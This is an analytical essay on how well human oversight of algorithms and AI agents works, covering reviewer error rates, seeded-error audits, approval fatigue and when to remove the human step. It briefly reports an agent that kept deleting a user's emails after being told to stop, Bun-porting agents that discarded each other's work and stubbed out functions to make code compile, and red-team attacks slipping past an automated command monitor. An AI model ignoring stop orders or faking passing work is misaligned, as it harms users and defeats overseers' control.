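Public agencies can also have staff who formally review outputs without a clear idea of what to look for. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the example of the Austrian Public Employment Service, which used an algorithm to inform decisions about what help to offer job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision. When the public raised concerns, the agency described it as a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review.

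Advisers who are told both that the algorithm is more precise than they are and that it is only a second opinion have the authority to depart from it but don't know when they should. The first description implies that departing from it will usually be a mistake, while the second means they need to know what it leaves out, such as a jobseeker's recent recovery from an illness. So the missing condition was probably information, particularly about when the algorithm tends to be wrong. Green does not say how often advisers overruled it, and the case is better evidence of how an agency defends a system than of how its staff behave.

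### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green read 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 proposed or enacted laws, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 documents about two contested kinds of risk score in the United States. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
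2. That condition protects people only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and improve on them.
3. Overseers can't do this reliably.
4. So the oversight leaves most of the original risk in place.
5. The requirement also reassures officials and the public, and moves blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it.
6. So policies on human oversight make flawed algorithms look legitimate.

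There is good evidence for the first step in some places. A Washington State law lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". In the case of the man sentenced to six years, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld his sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out the contradiction in this, since there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. The step fits the EU's AI Act less well, because human oversight is only one of the Act's conditions.

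The third step matters most. Green cites London police officers who judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants, which put more people in jail before trial and widened racial disparities. The newer experiments mostly support him, but they also show that people catch some errors. In the dermatology study, physicians kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by a screening tool for child welfare cases.

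A check that catches two thirds of such errors would be well worth having if it did no damage elsewhere. But in the dermatology study, physicians replaced CORA's correct answers with wrong ones more than twice as often as they corrected its wrong answers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The physicians detected some errors but did not achieve synergy. Green's third step is therefore stronger as a claim about bad overrides than as a claim that people never notice mistakes.

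Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human role is only a formality. This test is a problem for regulators because a reviewer could pass it by overriding at random. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment disagreed with the AI often enough to pass, but its bias still affected their choices.

The fifth step has the least evidence behind it. The Austrian agency and the Wisconsin court cited human review to justify using an algorithm, but we don't know whether they would have rejected the algorithm without it. If an agency would adopt the system anyway, abolishing the review requirement leaves the same algorithm without even a weak check. The Cigna case supports Green better, although Cigna is a private company. A doctor's signature made a bulk denial look like a medical judgment, and one former executive said the legal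 department had approved the idea. Green's proposal, which puts the burden on the agency before it adopts a system, assumes only that nobody should take it for granted that oversight works, so it doesn't require showing that oversight makes things worse.

### Changing the reviewer's work

When people fail at oversight, somebody else has usually chosen the conditions they work under, so an obvious reply to Green is to change those conditions. He accepts that this could help but doubts that it can solve the problem. The evidence so far is mixed and depends on which conditions are changed.

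Showing reviewers the system's explanations has worked poorly as a safeguard. In a randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. CORA's citations seem to have had a similar effect. An explanation from the system isn't independent information, even when it looks like it.

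Reviewers can still defer to a wrong answer when they are asked to decide before seeing the system's, though this method looks better and Green counts it among the promising ones. The physicians who used CORA all recorded their own answer first, and most still abandoned it when a wrong answer seemed well supported. The specification for the hiring tool includes the same step. It is worth keeping, partly because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the score, but an employer shouldn't rely on it alone.

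Reviewers need enough time for a real review, but they may still defer to the AI when they have it. The 1.2 seconds per claim in the Cigna case is too short for any doctor to judge one. But in *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts adopted the AI's errors roughly 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though the estimates made under time pressure seemed to end up further from the truth.

Researchers know less about motivation. Participants in the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve design considerations for overseers' screens, but they did not measure in the workshops whether such screens help people catch more errors. Bainbridge's simpler suggestion was to let plant operators run the process by hand for a short period in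 every shift. She also warned against making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

The effort of overriding is one of the easiest conditions to change, but whether to make it harder or easier depends on the reviewers. Allegheny County has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, and would have suited the physicians who too often rejected CORA's correct advice. At Cigna it would have made things worse, because reviewers hardly ever overrode the system. An employer therefore has to find out whether its reviewers more often accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Until it knows, it could ask for a one-line reason for a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort.

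None of these changes affects the system's purpose. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. In a presentation, the company estimated that with this change it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. It also expected "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Doctors with ten minutes for each file could have approved claims for patients whose records justified an exception, but someone else would still have decided what was on the list.

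## How to test whether intervention works

An employer that gives its recruiter more time or a better screen still has to check whether the recruiter now catches more of the hiring tool's mistakes. Oversight is effective if it measurably lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, and Gaube and colleagues define it similarly. To test this, the employer has to compare the decisions it made with those it would have made without the recruiter.

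### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what an organisation needs to know:

- Detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.
- Wrongful override rate: the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.
- Time per case: how long the reviewer spends on each output.
- Time to stop: how long it takes from the first sign of a fault until the system can do no more harm.
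- Outcome with and without the reviewer: how many errors take effect in each case.

Time per case is the easiest to measure because the software can log it. A very short time can prove that a review failed, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim did, but a long one is not proof of a good review. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A recruiter who spends 11 minutes on each of 100 applications and one minute on each of another 100 averages six minutes, which is what the specification for the hiring tool allows.

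*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the time it takes to stop an AI agent into three parts: from the agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. It cites an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Measuring only how fast someone responded would have missed that last delay. Delays also grow when many alerts arrive at once. At 50 reviews a week, the rate Anthropic has reported, a backlog of 5,000 alerts would take almost two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

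The employer can compare outcomes with and without the recruiter's review while still having every application reviewed. AESIA recommends logging both the tool's proposal and the recruiter's final decision. With such a log, an independent assessor can read a random sample of applications without seeing either, then count how often each was right.

A cheaper method is to wait for people to discover defects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect they find in AI-generated work, how severe it was, how long it took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the output. This method captures real errors, but reviewed outputs may have more defects than unreviewed ones because the company sent its riskiest work to reviewers. It also misses defects that nobody finds. For example, an employer rarely has a reason to look again at an applicant it wrongly rejected.

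### When review adds errors

Suppose a system produces *N* outputs, of which a share *e* are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes a share *f* of the right ones. If the reviewer corrects every mistake they catch, the number of errors left is

*N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

The term with *d* counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the term with *f* counts those the reviewer introduced. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 50% and a wrongful override rate of 3%. The system makes 20 errors, and the reviewer catches 10 of them. The reviewer also wrongly changes about 29 of the 980 correct outputs, which brings the total after review to about 39 errors, compared with 20 before.

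With 49 right outputs for every wrong one, review reduces the number of errors only if the detection rate, *d*, is more than 49 times *f*, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. If *d* is 50%, *f* has to stay below about 1%, so a reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs adds more errors than they remove. With the same *d* and *f*, that reviewer would reduce errors if the system were wrong more than about 5.7% of the time.

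The dermatology experiment with the AI assistant CORA had a similar result, if we treat CORA's answers as the outputs and the physicians as the reviewers. With *d* at about 34% and *f* at about 10%, the physicians' review increased the number of errors from 92 to 128.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who steps in on weaker evidence catches more mistakes but also spoils more correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The table uses the standard model of such tasks, which assumes normally distributed evidence, to compare reviewers who are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they intervene.

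| Readiness to intervene | Detection rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors left (20 without review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant | 11% | 0.1% | 19 |
| Reluctant | 24% | 0.5% | 20 |
| As in the example | 50% | 3% | 39 |
| Suspicious | 73% | 10% | 103 |

At best, such a reviewer removes about one error in 1,000 outputs. To do much better, they would need more skill or better information.

These figures count every error as equally bad. If missed errors cost more than wrongful overrides, review can pay even though it increases the number of errors. It is worthwhile if

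*e* × *d* × *c*(missed error) > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *c*(wrongful override) + *c*(review),

where *c* stands for cost and *c*(review) is the cost of reviewing one case. In the example, leaving aside the reviewer's time, a missed error has to cost about three times as much as a wrongful override.

Suppose the 1,000 outputs are rejections of job applicants. A missed error deprives a good applicant of the chance of a job, while a wrongful override makes the employer spend an hour interviewing someone unsuitable. Reading the applications at six minutes each takes 100 hours and the needless interviews take 29, so the employer spends about 13 hours for each of the 10 good applicants it recovers, which it may well consider worthwhile. If the outputs were diagnoses, and a wrong change harmed a patient as much as a missed mistake, the same reviewer would do more harm than good, because there would be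 29 wrong changes and only 10 corrected mistakes.

### Why an override rate proves nothing on its own

Organisations can easily count how often a reviewer overrules a system, but very different combinations of system and reviewer can produce the same count. The count is *N*[*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*], where *N* is the number of decisions reviewed, *e* is the share the system gets wrong, *d* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer overrules, and *f* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer overrules.

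| System and reviewer | *e* | *d* | *f* | Overrides per 1,000 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewer | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 2 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10 | 90 |
| Accurate system, reviewer who overrides at random | 1% | 5% | 5% | 50 | 59 |

The attentive and inattentive reviewers each overrule the system in 1% of cases, but the inattentive one leaves 45 times as many errors. The random reviewer looks the most independent of the three but makes an accurate system much worse.

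EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives an example of this ambiguity. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS points out that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves. To decide between these explanations, evaluators would need to know how often the recommendations were wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

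In 2019, the ICO suggested that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This is a better warning sign than agreement alone, because an attentive reviewer of an accurate system would also agree nearly always but could show the assessments.

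Overall rates can also hide which people get a proper review. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager prioritises candidates the tool marks green, may review some amber ones, and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The manager's overall detection rate could look acceptable even if the rate for red candidates is close to zero. The employer should therefore calculate *d* and *f* separately for each colour.

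### Tests with known mistakes

Real errors are poor test material because they are rare and nobody knows where they are. Suppose an auditor re-reads all 39 overrides in the example with 1,000 outputs and finds that 10 were justified. Any errors the reviewer missed are among the other 961 outputs. If the auditor reads a random 150 of these and finds two errors, the 95% confidence interval for the total number missed is about 4 to 45. The reviewer could therefore have caught fewer than 20% of the errors or more than 70%.

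A seeded-error test avoids this problem by inserting known mistakes into the work. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give two established examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Anthropic used the same method when it showed paid testers a plainly dangerous command. Pistillo and colleagues say Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but they know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

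If a recruiter catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, the detection rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take nearly 300 seeded errors.

The test must also include correct outputs, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overruling everything. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the recruiter catches 75% of its errors, review reduces errors only if *f*, the share of correct decisions the recruiter wrongly changes, is below about 1.5%. If the recruiter wrongly changes 3 of 100 correct decisions, the true rate could be from 1% to 8.5%, so the employer wouldn't know whether the review helps. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 1.5%, the employer would need to test the recruiter on about 200 correct decisions and see no wrongful overrides.

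Researchers testing AI reviewers of scientific papers have met the same design problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each paper to count false alarms and three copies with errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant. An employer could usefully grade errors the same way, because a recruiter who catches every blatant error and no subtle ones may get the same overall score as one who catches half of each.

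### Artificial errors, changed behaviour and live cases

Errors planted to test reviewers may be easier to find than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 planted errors that were too basic because AI models found them immediately. Making good ones required deleting text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. For the hiring tool, a planted error might be a summary that leaves out a qualification rather than one with an absurd score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. The employer could instead use mistakes the tool really made, but only those somebody has already found, which are probably the easier ones.

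People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate detection in ordinary work. The share of errors in the test matters too, because the EDPS notes that vigilance can decline when errors are rare. A batch of 40 wrong and 200 right decisions contains one error in six, compared with one in fifty in the example with 1,000 outputs. The employer could instead add ten seeded cases a month to the 200 applications the recruiter normally reads, which would take about an extra hour a month and provide 40 cases after four months. It seems fair to tell the recruiter that such cases exist, but not which ones.

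Testers can seed errors in live work only if a missed one can't hurt anybody. They can safely add an invented job applicant, but a false score could keep a real applicant from getting a job, and a false insulin dose could reach a patient. AESIA therefore restricts its "forced error" mode to test environments, where the deploying organisation uses it before release and in training. In AESIA's insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice this, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one, so the exercise also tests whether the doctor can correct the mistake. AESIA does not say how many errors to include or what share the doctor must catch.

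The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on awareness of automation bias, followed by one called "Testing for automation bias". In the table of contents published by DIN, the testing clause and the next one begin on the same page, so the testing clause is probably too short to prescribe a full test design. If it does require a test, it goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But the standard is mainly for developers, who may run the test with trial users, so an employer would still have to test its own recruiter.

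### Checklists or empirical tests?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for regulators and auditors to check whether an organisation meets the rules on human oversight. In the first, an auditor turns the legal requirements into a checklist and checks whether each item is in place. In the second, an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. For the hiring tool, the two approaches would produce different evidence about the same requirement.

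| Requirement | Evidence from a checklist | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | The recruiter attended a course on it | The recruiter rejects wrong scores in a mixed batch |
| Understanding the tool's limits | The recruiter received the instructions | The recruiter picks out applications the tool is likely to misread |
| Power to override | The software has an override button | The recruiter's changes reach the applicants |
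| Power to stop the tool | The software has a stop button | Staff stop it before the next rejections go out |

Checklists are cheap and resemble the way auditors already check other products, but they are better at proving that intervention fails than that it works. An auditor can tell without an experiment that the recruiter can't stop a tool with no stop button, but finding a button doesn't show whether anyone would press it in time. Langer and colleagues add that no list can be complete, because an auditor could always ask for something more specific, such as a maximum shift length.

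Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they cost much more. They require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Comparing different designs, such as several kinds of explanation on the reviewer's screen, often takes more than one study. Small companies would find such testing particularly hard.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when the checklist result isn't clear enough. But nominal oversight can produce a very clear checklist result. Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors who signed every denial, so a simple checklist might have raised no doubts. It seems better to choose which systems to test by how much harm a missed error could do.

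Neither approach sets a threshold for "effective". The AI Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, and Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. A single detection rate wouldn't work for every system, because the value of catching half the errors depends on how many there are, how much harm they do and how many correct outputs the reviewer spoils. A reasonable minimum is the cost inequality, which requires review to prevent more harm than it causes. Lawmakers and regulators should decide how much more to require.

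Even this minimum assumes that people can agree on which outputs are wrong. They can agree when the tool misreads a certificate, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so two assessors could examine the same rejections and calculate different values of *d* and *f*. In 2026, Gaube and colleagues still listed the evaluation of oversight as an open problem in the field.

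### What an auditor can ask for today

Auditors can already ask for evidence without waiting for a legal threshold. The ICO's audit toolkit expects a written test plan that gives the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerated error. It also expects a log of overrides with the reasons for them, and suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance, tells organisations to keep a record of how a person took part in a decision. Building on this, an auditor of the hiring tool could ask the employer for:

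- a log of the tool's proposal, the recruiter's decision, the time spent and the reason for any override;
- an independent reading of a random sample of decisions, including those the recruiter left unchanged;
- the latest seeded-error results, with the number of wrong and right cases and the margin of uncertainty;
- a timed drill in which staff stop the tool;
- the pass mark the employer set before the test, and what it did if the recruiter fell short.

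Many employers would probably struggle with these requests. In its recruitment study, the ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Employers also can't use the sample as a substitute for review. Under the draft guidance, ad hoc spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

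How often to repeat the tests is unsettled. The EDPS calls for regular external audits without saying how often, while Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Testing at both times makes sense, because a new model can make different mistakes and a new recruiter can miss mistakes that others would catch. The employer should also test every few months even if nothing has changed, since attention and skill can decline unnoticed.

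Testing more often helps only if there are enough cases. With 40 seeded errors in each of two rounds, the employer would notice a fall in the recruiter's detection rate from 75% to 50% only about two times in three. A small employer may never have that many cases. The developer could pool results from all its customers to learn whether people who use its review screen generally catch the tool's errors, but this wouldn't show whether a particular recruiter does.

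## When nobody can act in time or improve the result

An employer may test its recruiter, allow more time, improve the screen, test again, and still find that the review does no good. The tool may act before anyone can react, produce more than anyone can read, or be right more often than the recruiter. Gaube and colleagues say their field has yet to answer what to do when effective oversight is impossible. The employer can keep the human step where it is, move it to another point, or drop it, and the best choice depends on why the review fails.

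### Systems that act too fast

If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice an obstacle and press the brake pedal, a car at 72 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. Automatic emergency braking is meant to save those 30 metres, so requiring the driver's approval would defeat its purpose. People can only set limits in advance, such as how sensitive the brakes are. Baum and Laux suggest that AI agents may also need limits set in advance, because people who only react may not keep up with an agent's speed and scale.

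Many fast systems don't need to be fast, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. She would have lost nothing if the agent had waited an hour. It was able to act without her approval because the approval step was only an instruction that no software enforced. A mail program that kept deleted messages for a month would also have given her plenty of time to restore them.

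Whether people should intervene in real time therefore depends on whether waiting does harm. If it doesn't, the organisation can keep the approval step or veto and have the software enforce it. If waiting causes the harm the system is meant to prevent, as with braking, people have to choose the settings beforehand and correct them after reviewing near misses. The draft standard listed by DIN has a separate heading for cases where real-time intervention is infeasible. A developer who claims this ought to show that a delay would hurt someone, not merely that the product is quick.

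Moving the decision also changes who needs to be competent. An engineer with test data must know how often the car brakes for a plastic bag, and how often it fails to brake for a child, at each setting. A regulator probably also needs to be able to check the engineer's work.

### A million lines of code under one engineer

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, or roughly 49,000 lines a day. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do this by hand.

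Nobody could have read the result in that time. The change added about a million lines. If an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. At their fastest, the agents wrote more in a minute than that engineer could review in four hours.

Sumner read much of the code himself, alongside the original, but he controlled the result mostly through how he set up the work. He chose a mechanical translation that kept the old design, so that people could compare the two versions. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and read through the resulting guide. The agents tried the rules on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked only for faults in that code.

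When the agents went wrong, Sumner changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same folder began using commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later he asked for code that would compile, and the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify them. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

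He also decided when the work was good enough. All of Bun's existing tests had to pass, over 60,000 with more than a million individual checks, and he confirmed that they were really running. He then made the new code the main version, but held back the official release because he wasn't yet confident enough.

The translation is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. In one case, a placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. A comment beside the value marked it as temporary, so an engineer who read that line would probably have caught the fault. But 19 faults in half a million lines are a small drawback when the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model he used, so the account comes from an interested party. However, the programmer Simon Willison (2026)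 found the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it was already in wide use.

The human step could move because Bun already had human-written tests for the old version that worked equally well on the new one. But nobody has a list of which of the hiring tool's 1,800 rejected applicants deserved an interview, so an employer that stops reading rejections has to create its own standard by having people judge a sample without seeing the scores.

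### How users of software agents handle approval requests

An agent that asks permission for each action also makes more requests than people will review carefully. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

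People who are careful in other ways also approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger is evidently not enough to prevent the habit. The developers were volunteers describing their own behavior, and people probably understate a habit like this one.

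Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup" looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

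Interruptions are better evidence that users are paying attention, but many have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, users interrupted Claude Code most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupt more, but they may just be steering harder work.

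In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, human review would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. On these figures, human approval of routine commands is hardly worth keeping, even as a backup.

Approval looked more effective in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked roughly 60% of these, judging from the published counts. The tasks and people differed from Anthropic's, and the proportion of bad requests was also much higher, at more than one in three instead of one in dozens. Approval probably works better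 when there are few requests and a large share of them should be refused.

That suggests reserving approval for actions nobody can undo. In Anthropic's February sample, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, so an agent that needed approval only for those would ask about 8 times in 1,000 actions. Claude classified the actions and may have missed some irreversible ones. Anthropic argues against laws that require approval of every action, saying they add friction without necessarily adding safety. It has a commercial interest in this argument, but the evidence on routine approvals supports that position.

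### Systems that are more accurate than their reviewers

For years the main evidence on combining people with AI was Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did better when people were stronger than AI (*g* = 0.46) and worse when AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

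Two experiments they cite, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern. The dermatology experiment with the AI assistant CORA also fits it.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, people who are worse at the task need the AI's help more but are less able to judge when it is right.

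Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI such as chatbots, using AI agents for most of the searching and data extraction. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, and the gap was larger than before (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outliers reduces the gap to *g* = −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested were probably weaker than those in use now. As models improve, more tasks will move into the group where adding a person has tended to lower accuracy.

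Better AI may also make reviewers perform worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

Even where AI outperforms people on average, a person can still be useful in exceptional cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined medical settings and found that combining people with a stronger AI failed in four: reading MRI scans, reading heart traces and two endoscopy tasks. It succeeded in another endoscopy task, where people caught the AI's most critical errors. The paper calls such errors "broken leg" cases, after a standard example in psychology: a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but his neighbour knows he has just broken his leg. The neighbour can be right to overrule the formula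 even if he is generally a poor judge of cinema habits.

When a system is more accurate than its reviewers, an organisation should usually drop their general right to change any output and assign them to cases where they know something the system doesn't. For example, a recruiter can phone an applicant about an unreadable certificate and get information the system lacked. Re-reading the application would only add a second opinion on the same information. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this was a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

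Another option is to help reviewers learn by telling them whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis. When participants received this feedback, AI explanations were associated with better results than the better of the human or the AI achieved alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. This too is a correlation, but it is a reason to try feedback before removing the reviewer.

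Comparisons like these also need agreement on what counts as right, which is easy for a bird's species and hard for an applicant's merit.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Even a perfect measure of accuracy wouldn't settle whether a person should be involved, because people want more than accuracy from a decision. Someone who faces prison or loses a benefit may feel that such a serious decision deserves another person's attention. This appeal to dignity is a serious argument, but it depends on what the other person does. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial showed patients no respect. A rejected applicant gets more from someone who listens and gives reasons than from someone who silently confirms a score. Insisting on a person can also harm the people being judged. If a tool wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 good applicants and a recruiter wrongly rejects 10, insisting on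 the recruiter denies five more people an interview, and they might not consider that respectful.

People must also be able to contest a decision, which requires reasons, a record, and somebody with the power to reopen the case. None of this depends on a person having approved the original decision, so it is a reason to provide appeals rather than routine review.

Rare disasters give a better reason to keep a reviewer who is less accurate overall. A nurse may set insulin doses less well than a pump and still recognise a dose ten times too high. But reviewers become less attentive when disasters are rare, as probably happened to Anthropic's testers. If engineers can foresee a disaster, a fixed maximum dose is more dependable than a nurse's vigilance. The nurse is needed for disasters nobody foresaw, and can help only if there are few enough cases to examine and the nurse has information that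 doesn't come from the pump, such as how the patient looks.

Legitimacy is separate from accuracy. Courts and public agencies need people to accept decisions they dislike, and many people would refuse to accept a prison sentence from software, however consistent it was. Nor could anyone prove that the software's sentences were better, because there is no agreed list of correct ones to compare them with. These are strong reasons to have a judge who really decides. They give little support to having an official sign whatever the system proposes, because public acceptance would then rest on a false belief about who decides. Where an agency handles thousands of small cases, an official who can publicly defend and change the rule used to decide them probably does more for legitimacy than one who signs each letter.

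### Reasons to take the person out

The argument that human review adds errors is strong where the organisation has compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on its own task and found that review makes results worse. Without that comparison, the argument is only a presumption, because results varied widely between the pooled experiments. It also applies mostly to people who have the final say on every case, so it doesn't count against a recruiter who handles only unreadable certificates.

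Delay is a good reason to drop a human step only if waiting does more harm than the mistakes it prevents would. A five-day wait is a nuisance for a rejected job applicant but could be fatal for a patient in intensive care. In Bun's case, Sumner says the realistic alternative to the port was to skip it and keep fixing the same kinds of bug, so the choice was hardly between fast and slow review.

A reviewer who adds nothing can also give false reassurance, because managers may neglect other checks if they believe somebody is looking. But removing the reviewer doesn't remove this danger. Anthropic's automated check also misses some dangerous commands, and users who read that it is safer than manual review may stop watching altogether. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research attacked the check, which missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The remedy for both people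 and software is to measure how much each one misses and tell those who rely on it.

### What can replace a review of every output

An organisation that drops routine review still needs human judgment, but from different people.

| Substitute | Who needs competence | What they must be able to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance limits | Whoever sets the rules | Foresee serious harm, and commit to a rule before the case arises | Harm that nobody foresaw |
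| Sampled review | Auditor | Judge cases unaided, and draw a large enough random sample | Rare faults, and single errors that do great damage |
| Automatic safe stop | Engineers, and the staff who restart the system | Define a state in which waiting is harmless, and find the fault before restarting | Systems that can't safely stop |
| Appeal to a person | Reviewer who took no part in the decision | Judge the original documents afresh, with power to change the result | People who don't know they were wronged, and harm nobody can undo |
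| Justification before adoption | The institution's managers and evaluators, and those who approve its case | Compare people, the system and both on the real task | Systems that change after approval |

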